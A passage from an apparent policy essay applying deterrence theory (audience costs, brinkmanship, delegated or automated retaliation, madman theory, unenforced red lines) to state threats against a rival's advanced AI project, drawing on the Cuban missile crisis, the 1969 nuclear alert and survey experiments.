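Defenders of the theory reply that historians should expect to find few punishments. If leaders who back down are punished heavily, sensible leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so there are consequences to study. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to get around the problem by estimating audience costs from the pattern of real disputes, using a model in which countries also consider future conflicts. Their estimates draw on actual behaviour but depend on how well the model describes what governments were thinking.

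Both sides can explain why leaders avoid clear threats. Leaders may fear the audience cost, or they may think such threats are unwise for other reasons. In both cases, a president is unlikely to announce exactly which Chinese AI project would bring an attack without having already decided to attack it.

### China's leaders and public opinion

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still be punished for an empty threat. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat faces audience costs if powerful colleagues have a reason to punish an empty threat and can coordinate to do so, and if foreign governments can see that this could happen. She found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs.

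Tomz asked the British politicians he interviewed whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down. Forty-six per cent chose the democrat, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and the rest saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator said that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Several added that a dictator who falls may be killed, while a defeated prime minister can retire.

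Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved of inaction more when it followed an explicit threat to use force, as audience-cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague, tough statements even when the government took no action afterward. A Chinese leader could therefore become more popular by warning of severe consequences for American AI projects, without becoming any more likely to attack them.

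Explanations for retreat seem to work in China too. In another survey experiment, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese leaders could reduce public opposition to backing down, for instance by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country or accepting UN mediation. The government's control of domestic media would make such explanations easier to spread.

Each government would also have to recognise the pressures on the other. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments think about democratic leaders' audience costs in the way the theory requires, because people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is. American officials could read angry posts on Chinese social media, but could hardly tell whether senior party officials were able or willing to punish Xi Jinping.

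### A public threat against an AI project

Audience costs do not add credibility to threats of covert sabotage, which are the threats people find most believable in the case of AI. Voters cannot punish a president for failing to carry out a threat they never heard about. The same is true of a private warning from one leader to another, unless somebody leaks it.

A leader can back out of a public threat more easily if the red line is vague. A president who had threatened to act against fully automated AI research could insist that humans in the Chinese laboratory were still making some of the decisions, and the public would have no way to check.

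The president could also say that the intelligence had changed. According to Snyder and Borghard, the Reagan administration backed down from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft. Assessments of a rival's AI will often be less certain than a report about aircraft, and new ones will arrive every few weeks. A president might have good reason to revise a judgement several times during a crisis, so it would be easy to claim falsely that new intelligence justified backing down.

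A third way out is to claim that the government has already acted. The president could hint that secret measures had set the project back, whether or not they had. China would know if its project was running normally, but might have little reason to tell American voters.

Even a president who had no such excuse might care little about an audience cost in a decision this large. A president who believed that a mistake could lead to nuclear war would probably accept a temporary drop in approval. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, an audience cost of 3 lowers the chance of disaster needed to justify an attack from 0.24 to 0.18. If the rival's success and a war would both be ten times as bad, the same audience cost lowers it only from 0.204 to 0.198.

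Voters might even welcome the retreat, judging by their reaction to threats in trade disputes. In *Trade Rage*, Clark found that Americans disapprove of a president who threatens to raise tariffs but generally support backing down, apparently because they do not want to pay higher prices. A strike on Chinese data centres could disrupt trade and lead to attacks on American cities, so many people might be relieved if it never happened.

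None of these surveys asked about attacking a foreign AI project, so public support for such an attack is unknown. Most of the security scenarios involved helping a country that had been invaded, a cause much easier to explain than stopping an AI system from improving itself. If AI had just caused a disaster, people might demand an attack, and the president would then be under pressure to act even without having made a threat.

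A public commitment to defend a country's own AI would probably bind a leader more than a threat to attack a rival's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance. It calls for clear government policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, so the proposal is about protecting a country's own AI rather than attacking a rival's.

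If an American president promised to retaliate for a strike on American data centres, everyone would know when the promise applied, and much of the public would probably want retaliation anyway. Chinese leaders would then have to expect a higher risk of war from a strike, which would make their own threat to launch one less credible. The promise would be less effective against covert sabotage, because the president could say that nobody knew who was responsible.

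## Threats that take the decision out of the leader's hands

An audience cost gives a leader a reason to carry out a threat, but the leader still decides whether to do so. A rival may doubt that anyone would knowingly choose war with a nuclear power. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a leader who would never choose war could still choose to raise the chance of one, and that the rival might give way to end the danger.

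### The threat that leaves something to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes threats that leave something to chance. If a man in a boat threatens to capsize it and drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him. But the companion has a good reason to start rowing if the man rocks the boat so hard that it might tip over by accident. Between states, the chance comes from false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misread intentions and officers who exceed their orders. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising such a risk.

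Schelling thought that taking the decision out of the leader's hands was very different from keeping an enemy guessing. A leader who says that an attack may follow, but keeps the decision, admits that it may not. An enemy who expects the leader to prefer peace when the moment comes will not take the threat seriously. This is a problem for the deliberate ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend only if they are wrong to expect that a threatened government would prefer to attack. If they are right, the rival has reason to worry even though the leader still decides.

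A small daily risk of war adds up over a long crisis. If each day of a crisis over an AI project carries a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through ten days without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of war. Over 30 days, the chance of war is 45 per cent. Getting through the first ten days does not make the eleventh any safer. Schelling compared a government that took comfort from such an escape to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and decides that the game is not dangerous.

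Schelling thought small risks suited compellence particularly well. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the enemy complies. A box that was certain to start a war on the first day would give the enemy no time to obey. A government could create a similar risk around an AI project, without damaging any data centres, by stopping ships that carry chips to the rival or by putting its own forces on alert. In August 2026 an article in War Room, published by the US Army War College, proposed using Schelling's idea to deter China over Taiwan.

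### Who gives way first

A state's critical risk is the highest chance of war it will bear before it concedes. If a state measures its losses against getting its way, and expects to get its way unless war breaks out, its critical risk is:

loss from conceding ÷ loss from war

If a leader sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will cause a loss of 1,000, letting it continue means an expected loss of 300. If a war would also mean a loss of 1,000, the leader's critical risk is 30 per cent. If the rival would lose 100 by stopping and 1,000 in a war, its critical risk is 10 per cent. When both sides know these figures and the risk of war keeps rising, the rival should give way at once, because it can already see that it would be the first to give way. But if the rival believes that stopping would leave it permanently second, and counts that as a loss of 400, its critical risk is 40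 per cent and the threatening leader should give way.

An AI project also has a finishing date, which the rival can try to reach. If the rival's critical risk is 10 per cent and the daily chance of war is 2 per cent, it would hold out if it needed only five more days, because the total risk would be just under 10 per cent, but it would stop if it needed ten. This pressure works better early in the project, when the threatening government has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

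The finished AI might also change the figures. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) quotes Clinton's undersecretary of defence, who warned that if the United States had no missile defences, aggressors might think they could coerce it by threatening its cities. If superintelligence gave the rival defences that cut its loss from war to 250, its critical risk would rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

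In practice neither side knows the other's critical risk. Political scientist Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models a crisis as a series of moves in which each state is unsure of its opponent's resolve. This uncertainty can make the more resolute state give way first. Suppose the next move carries a 5 per cent chance of war. The rival, which would lose 100 by conceding, sees an even chance that the move will make its opponent back down, and plans to concede if the opponent does not. The rival's expected loss from the move is about 98, slightly less than from conceding, so it makes the move. The threatening leader, who would lose 300 by conceding, sees only a one-in-ten chance that the rival will back down. The same move would give the leader an expected loss of about 307, so conceding is better, even though the leader's critical risk is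 three times the rival's.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. A 2011 memo published by the Stanton Foundation examined 54 nuclear crises and found that the state with the stronger nuclear forces tended to win, but that the political stakes did not predict the winner. The first finding fits the formula if a stronger state expects to lose less in a war. The second does not, although how much a government cared is much harder to measure than how many warheads it had. Other researchers have since disputed the advantage of having more weapons.

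In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, a later model by Powell, a state that uses more force also raises the risk of nuclear war. The more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a limited conventional option that would succeed without escalating further than it wants. On this account, the opponent gives way because the attack would work, and the attacker tries to keep any risk of nuclear war low. A government that could reliably disable an AI project with a few missiles would have little need for brinkmanship, but for a government without that ability, it might be one of the few ways to put pressure on the rival.

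### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval quarantine, which stopped further weapons from arriving but could not remove the missiles already there. The quarantine put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, because American and Soviet ships might start shooting at each other. The United States also raised the alert level of its nuclear bombers and missiles. Kennedy took these risks on purpose, and Khrushchev could see them.

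Other risks arose without either leader choosing them. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after its pilot lost his way. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles, as was standard during an alert. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. American radars that had been hastily turned to face south gave false warnings of missiles. Kennedy also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, or that Soviet submarines near the quarantine line carried nuclear torpedoes. By some accounts, the captain of one submarine wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping small explosives to force it to surface, and another officer talked him out of it.

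A risk could influence a leader only if the leader knew about it. The downing of the U-2 over Cuba alarmed both governments and probably hastened a settlement. The nuclear torpedo made the crisis much more dangerous but gave Moscow no bargaining power, because nobody in Washington knew about it. A government that sets out to create a 2 per cent risk may therefore unknowingly create a larger one and gain no advantage from the extra risk.

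On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev is usually seen as having been less willing than Kennedy to keep running the risk, but both leaders made concessions to end the danger.

Kennedy's reported estimate of the danger is hard to reconcile with the idea of critical risk. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant nuclear war and was following the formula, he must have thought that leaving the missiles in Cuba would be at least a third as bad as that. Yet his defence secretary had told him that the missiles made little difference to the military balance. Kennedy may have been speaking loosely, or he may never have weighed the two losses against each other.

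### Why chance still needs a decision

Powell objected in 1985 that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself. Somebody must still decide to respond with nuclear weapons, and a rational leader would not. If both sides know this, an accident poses no risk of nuclear war, and neither side has a reason to give way.

Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), accept that leaders nearly always still make the decision, but argue that danger remains because an opponent cannot be sure what a frightened or humiliated person will choose. They describe three sources of risk. Accidents can force a leader to make a decision. Leaders can lose control of themselves or act on a false alarm. They can also lose control of other people, such as an officer who disobeys orders or an enemy who sees a limited attack as the start of a larger one.

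Emotion can make a leader more or less likely to carry out a threat. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. People also want revenge for its own sake, which makes retaliation more likely than weighing the consequences would suggest. Leaders tend to overestimate how well they can control events and to see an opponent as more united than it is. During the Cuban missile crisis, seeing the Soviets as united could have led Kennedy to treat the shooting down of an American U-2 as Khrushchev's decision. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down an American plane, but he chose to wait.

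Kennedy's restraint can support either side of the argument. He kept control of the decision and made it sensibly, as Powell would expect of a rational leader. But neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy's own air force could have been certain that he would. Pauly and McDermott chose examples to illustrate their theory, so their article shows that emotion can matter in a crisis but not how often it does. They also cite the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, who think brinkmanship is largely a myth because leaders in real crises try hard to stay in control.

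In a crisis over AI, decisions after an accident might be especially hard to predict. An American president would know roughly how to interpret a collision between two ships. But if a Chinese laboratory's computers failed during a stand-off, the Chinese government would have to decide within days whether the cause was a bug or an American attack, and might believe its whole future depended on the answer.

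### Authority delegated in advance

A leader can also give up part of the choice before a crisis begins. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved the principle that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or had already killed him. The commanders received detailed instructions in 1959. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents up to Reagan continued to delegate this authority in various circumstances.

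In theory, delegation makes a threat more credible because an officer under attack may be more willing to fire than a president in Washington. Soon after Kennedy took office, his national security adviser warned him that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet military action. A Soviet leader who had read that warning would have had a strong reason to be careful.

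But Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret. He wanted to ensure that the United States could retaliate, and he worried about how allies would react if they found out. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 campaign, President Johnson told the public that only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons. Soviet planners may have suspected otherwise, but a commitment they had not heard of could not deter them.

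Leaders also tend to take back delegated authority when it might be used. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government had considered letting its commander on the island use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion without asking Moscow. On 22 October, hours before Kennedy announced the quarantine, it ordered him not to use them without Moscow's approval. Khrushchev could have tried to frighten Kennedy by leaving the decision to the commander and telling Kennedy so, but he evidently cared more about avoiding a war he had not chosen.

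### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an American attack had killed its leaders. Once an official had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker. A person still made the last decision, though few people would have hesitated in those conditions.

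The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, and the American public first heard of it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It can therefore have done little to deter an American attack. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said that it was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders, which it could do whether or not the Americans knew about it. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation was certain, they would not have to launch their missiles at the first uncertain warning.

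Announcing such a system would not have been enough, because the American government would also have had to believe that it existed, that it was switched on and that Soviet leaders would not override it. The best proof would have been technical details, but these might also have helped the Americans disable the system.

### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable to its targets. In September 2023, they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from President Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack if NATO did so. Half read that Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, while the rest read that an AI system would launch automatically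 and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

Respondents found the explicit threats more believable than the vague one. After the vague threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation added to the effect. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the AI group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. The AI group also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher.

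The researchers then made the test harder by removing the statement that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. In February 2024, about 1,060 people still found the automated threat more credible on average, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line.

In October 2024 they gave the harder version to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three threats. The table shows their average answers.

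| | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the one that left the decision to Putin, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down from a computer would be easier to explain to voters.

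The politicians' result matters most for AI, because they are closest to the people who would make the decision. It suggests that automation might raise s, the rival's estimate of the chance of attack, by very little. The experiments also removed two of the hardest problems, convincing the rival that the system is switched on and detecting the trigger. Respondents learned from their own side's intelligence that the system was on, and the trigger was a missile launch or a flight of strike aircraft, which radar can detect.

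### An automatic attack on an AI project

An automatic response to fully automated AI research would have to depend on a much less reliable trigger. No sensor can detect that humans have stopped supervising a laboratory, so a system would have to infer it from signs such as power use, chip purchases and intercepted messages, all of which could have innocent explanations.

As an invented example, a system that checks a rival once a month might detect 90 per cent of real crossings of the red line and give a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months without one. If the chance that the rival has crossed the line in a given month is 2 per cent, only about 27 per cent of alarms will be correct. The rest would trigger automatic attacks on a rival that had kept within the limit. Whatever the exact figures, most attacks would be mistaken whenever false alarms are more common than real crossings.

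Such errors would also weaken deterrence. A rival that never crossed the line would still have a 46 per cent chance of being attacked within a year, so stopping would protect it much less. In the earlier example, where the rival gains 100 by finishing and loses 100 if attacked, it stops when s is above 0.5. If it expects a 46 per cent chance of attack even after stopping, it stops only when s is above 0.73.

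The Soviet Union had trouble with both kinds of judgement. In September 1983 its early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the computer was wrong. An automatic system would have had nobody to overrule the computer. Soviet intelligence also used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare the same year. A program that judged whether a rival was close to superintelligence would be more like VRYAN than a missile radar, because its output would depend heavily on what its designers already believed.

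Other countries might exploit the trigger too. A rival that knew which signs would set it off could hide them, perhaps by spreading its research across several sites. A third state that wanted the two countries to fight could fake the signs. Keeping the trigger secret would make both harder, but then the rival would not know what it had to avoid.

Delegating the decision is more plausible than automating it, particularly for covert sabotage. Secret access to a laboratory's network may last only hours after an engineer notices something odd, and a president may not be available to approve an attack in that time. In 2018 President Trump made it easier for the Pentagon to conduct cyber operations without White House approval for each one. An officer with standing orders to disrupt a training run could act sooner than a president, and a rival might think the officer more likely to act. But the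 officer would have to decide what counted as automated research, and might start a crisis by guessing wrong.

Leaders therefore have good reason to keep the ability to cancel an attack. A president who had committed the country to an automatic attack could not call it off if new intelligence showed that the alarm was false, or if the rival offered to stop an hour after the deadline. China, France, Britain and the United States have all committed to limiting the role of AI and automation in nuclear command. Governments that want a person to decide on retaliation after a nuclear attack are unlikely to let a machine start a war based on disputed evidence, such as a laboratory's electricity use.

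A government might accept an automatic response if it could reverse the damage afterwards. For example, it could pass a law that suspended chip exports to the rival whenever inspectors lost access to certain data centres. A false alarm would then disrupt some trade, and both sides could check whether inspectors had been let in. But the rival might well accept the loss of some chips in order to finish first.

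## Whether it helps to appear irrational

A leader who keeps control of the decision to attack can still try to make the threat credible by appearing irrational. If bombing a nuclear-armed state over an AI project would be irrational, a rival might take the threat seriously only from a leader it considered irrational. Strategists call this idea madman theory.

### Ellsberg's blackmailer

The American strategist Daniel Ellsberg developed the theory that appearing irrational can help in lectures he gave in March 1959. In one, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), he notes that threats are naturally a little implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener, or even be irrational. In another, on the political uses of madness, he describes a blackmailer who threatens war unless another state meets a demand. If war would be disastrous for both, he argues,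 a "convincingly mad" blackmailer is more likely to succeed. Schelling also thought that being rational could be a handicap in some conflicts.

Ellsberg told the political scientist Roseanne McManus that he had meant the lectures to warn Americans how their enemies might behave. A historian writing for History News Network found no sign that Schelling, Ellsberg or Henry Kissinger recommended a madman strategy in the late 1950s.

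People call leaders mad for at least three reasons: they have extreme goals, they don't care how much harm a war would do, or nobody can predict what they will do. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, a leader attacks if the chance of disaster from the rival's project is above 0.24. If the leader has an extreme goal and thinks the rival's success would be twice as bad, that threshold falls to 0.12. If the leader instead thinks a war would be half as bad, it falls to 0.14. An unpredictable leader has no fixed threshold, and might attack at 0.1 or hold back at 0.5.

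Ellsberg thought unpredictability could work for a blackmailer who was "at least 1% likely to do anything". By the earlier formula, though, a 1 per cent chance of attack stops a rival only if it would lose at least 99 times as much from being attacked as it would gain by finishing its AI project. A rival might expect to lose that much in a nuclear war, but not from an attack that damaged a training run.

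In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) groups extreme goals and indifference to losses together as "extreme preferences", because a leader with either still weighs the consequences. She contrasts this with acting on anger or mood. She also distinguishes madness that opponents think is limited to certain issues or provocations from madness they think is part of the leader's character. The table gives her predictions, with the leader she studied as an example of each.

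| | Confined to some issues or provocations | Part of the leader's character |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler, 1938) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein, before the 2003 invasion) |
| Decisions driven by emotion | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev, over Berlin) | Harmful (Muammar Gaddafi, in the 1980s) |

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him half mad, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences, and that they gave way partly because they hoped he wanted only to unite Germans. Six months later he occupied the Czech lands, which went beyond that aim, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

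McManus warns that other things also affected these outcomes, so the four cases make her argument plausible without proving it. Iraq and Libya were far weaker than the United States, which could bomb or invade them at little risk to itself. China and the United States could not attack each other at so little risk.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Richard Nixon coined the term "madman theory" in 1968, when he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". In the spring of 1969, as president, he had the navy practise laying mines, hoping North Vietnam would expect a blockade. When that failed, he and Kissinger, his national security adviser, threatened severe measures unless North Vietnam made concessions by 1 November. Burr and Kimball (2015) found that Nixon planned a campaign of mining and bombing but dropped it in October,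 with large antiwar protests approaching, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) describes how the air force put more bombers on alert and stopped training flights, while the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. Some units stopped using their radios. The air force also planned for nuclear-armed bombers to circle over eastern Alaska from 26 October. Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to notice and press its North Vietnamese ally to compromise. He did not want the American public or allied governments to find out, and even the commanders didn't know the alert's purpose.

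The Pentagon also chose measures that would not alarm the Soviets too much. It rejected extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because they might cause an incident. This caution was sensible, but it made it harder for Nixon to look reckless.

The Soviet navy noticed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge 2020) cites later interviews in which Soviet policymakers said they had known that some American forces were changing their status, but had no idea why. The Soviet Union was in a border crisis with China, so Vietnam was not the only possible explanation. When the Soviet ambassador asked to see Nixon, Kissinger hoped for a breakthrough on Vietnam, but the Soviet position did not change.

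Even if the Soviets had understood the message, they might not have believed it. Nixon had been in national politics for more than 20 years and had a reputation for shrewdness. One Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly used alerts and leaks to exaggerate his intentions.

During the alert, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, relaxed some of its safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, call the result "the worst of all worlds", because the alert was dangerous and achieved nothing. According to the paper's abstract, officials and officers resisted some of the president's orders and carried out others only in part. The Soviets were therefore trying to interpret a signal that differed from the one Nixon had ordered.

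Nixon's purpose is not completely certain. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records Kissinger saying that he was sending signals around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reported that State Department historians, who had access to classified records, found no definitive explanation for the alert. If Nixon had another aim, the episode is a weaker test of madman theory. It is still good evidence that a secret military signal can easily go unexplained. An American alert meant as a warning about AI could look to China like preparation for a war over Taiwan.

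### Other leaders' reputations for madness

Khrushchev made a much more public effort to seem dangerous. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin and threatened war. Some Western officials thought him unstable. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected him to commit irrational acts, and Britain's foreign secretary compared him to Hitler. But Nixon, then vice president, met him in Moscow and decided his table-pounding was for show. Khrushchev also moved missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them at the time. He eventually settled for a summit.

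Khrushchev tried again in 1961 with threats against West Germany and an order to test the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time of the test, he had already decided to wall off West Berlin instead. Seitz and Talmadge conclude that Western leaders could not believe he would deliberately start a nuclear war that would devastate his own country. A nuclear power's threat to attack another's AI development faces the same doubt, so appearing irrational may add little to the threat's credibility.

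Allies can make such a threat still less believable. In 1950 President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days, and Truman eventually promised to consult Britain before using them. Japan and South Korea host American bases that China might hit in retaliation for a strike on its data centres, so they would have a strong reason to restrain a president who seemed ready to order one.

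Seitz and Talmadge chose prominent cases, so they might have missed leaders who benefited from pretending to be irrational but attracted less attention. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, reduces that problem with a statistical comparison. She measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports and compared how they fared against foreign opponents. A reputation for madness hurt general deterrence. It sometimes hurt in crises too, though it could help under certain conditions. McManus thinks the harm comes from opponents not trusting such leaders to keep the peace, and she said in a talk with the same title as the paper that this is especially true when the reputation is very strong.

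These results cannot fully establish what causes the pattern, because journalists may call a leader mad for repeatedly getting into disputes. The study measures the overall strength of a reputation, so it does not directly test the predictions in McManus's table.

### Gains abroad and costs at home

Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning how a leader is described. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. This is more favourable to madman theory than most earlier research. However, survey respondents know much less about a foreign leader than the officials who would advise on a real threat, and those officials may be harder to fool.

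Schwartz argues that voters want a competent leader and dislike one who seems unstable. If foreign governments see that disapproval, they may expect the leader to give way. In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, he applies this to President Trump's 2025 trade war. Some trading partners offered to lower their barriers. But after an outcry from the public and business, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before he had made any deals. He then temporarily cut tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent without getting any specific, substantive concession. Schwartz thinks the retreat may also have shown that Trump was less crazy than he wanted people to believe.

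The president's own officials can also try to block his orders. In Trump's first term, his economic adviser Gary Cohn reportedly took a letter from Trump's desk to stop him from withdrawing from a trade agreement with South Korea. China might expect an official to block an order to bomb its data centres, although Schwartz notes that Trump's second-term advisers are more loyal.

### President Trump's use of unpredictability

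Trump has openly cultivated unpredictability for years. He has said that Xi Jinping would not dare to blockade Taiwan because Xi knows Trump is crazy. China has not blockaded Taiwan, but it has many other reasons not to. In 2017 Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", but its nuclear forces continued to grow during his first term.

Scholars have mostly been sceptical of the approach in Trump's second term as well. McManus (2025), in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, warned days after he returned to office that it could hurt his foreign policy. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, thought his administration's "strategic uncertainty" was unlikely to produce better deals. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that Nixon could appear dangerous only because the American government normally seemed so controlled, and that foreign governments may start to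 disregard a president's startling threats if he makes them every week.

The Iran war complicates this judgement, because Trump did use force. Reason's *War Hawks' 'Credibility' Obsession Makes America Less Credible* (2026) suggests that other countries may now be more certain that he is willing to use violence but less able to tell from his words what he wants. American and Iranian diplomats privately admitted that his statements made negotiations harder. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) noted in August that further military action had followed each of his claims that peace was near.

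A threat by Trump to attack China's AI development could fail even if Chinese leaders fully believed he might attack, because they might not know what they would have to do to prevent it.

### The promise that has to come with the threat

Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only if it implies a promise not to shoot if they stop. An erratic leader has trouble making that promise believable. If the leader attacks on a whim, the rival gains little safety by complying. If the leader always wants more, complying leads to another demand and may leave the rival weaker when it has to respond.

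An erratic leader therefore weakens deterrence in the same way as an automatic system's false alarms. Let a be the chance that the rival suffers an attack even if it stops, and suppose that such an attack also costs it K. The rival does better to stop only when:

s > (G + a × K) / (G + K)

The table applies this to three imaginary leaders, with G and K both at 100.

| How the rival sees the leader | Chance of attack if it continues (s) | Chance of attack if it stops (a) | s must exceed | Rival's choice |
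|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.51 | Continue |
| Extreme about AI only | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.51 | Stop |
| Erratic about everything | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Continue |

The erratic leader's threat is as credible as one from the leader who is extreme only about AI, but it fails because stopping gives the rival too little protection. If the rival thinks an attack is equally likely whatever it does, a equals s and the condition becomes s > 1, which is impossible, so even a rival certain of being attacked would have no reason to stop.

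A promise to leave a state alone if it complies is harder to believe in a dispute over AI than in many other disputes. A state that gives up a disputed island keeps its army, but a state that stops its most advanced AI research may be giving up technology it expects to need for its defence. If its opponent seems erratic, finishing the research quickly may look safest. The red line may also have to move as AI improves, so even a reasonable government might make stricter demands a year later. If those demands came from a leader known for changing terms, they would look like proof that complying will always lead to more demands.

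Covert sabotage, the most believable form of attack, poses a further problem because the rival cannot see whether the attacker is holding back. After halting its AI development, the rival may find old intrusions in its networks and have no way of knowing whether anyone still intends to use them.

McManus's argument suggests that the most useful reputation would be limited to one issue. For example, a president could be predictable on trade and Taiwan but have said for years that fully automated AI research threatened the country's survival. That president would not need to act mad, and China would have more reason to think that it could avoid an attack by stopping such research. A written agreement could strengthen that assurance by ruling out attacks on any site where inspectors confirmed that the research had stopped. But China would still have to believe that the president and later presidents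 would honour the agreement.

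## Whether an unenforced warning weakens the next one

A government that threatens to attack an AI project may have failed to enforce its earlier warnings. Politicians often argue that a country must punish anyone who defies its warnings, because otherwise nobody will believe the next one. Scholars have disputed this since the 1990s, and two American warnings about other weapons suggest why the question is hard to settle.

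### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the military to secure the chemical weapons of Syria's government, which was fighting a civil war. Obama replied that a red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", according to the White House transcript. He said there would be enormous consequences but did not specify them.

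The warning did not deter President Bashar al-Assad. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, dates the first chemical attack to 23 December, four months after the warning. *Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton 2016) counts 11 attacks that had gone unanswered by 21 August 2013. That day Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, at rebel-held suburbs in Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people.

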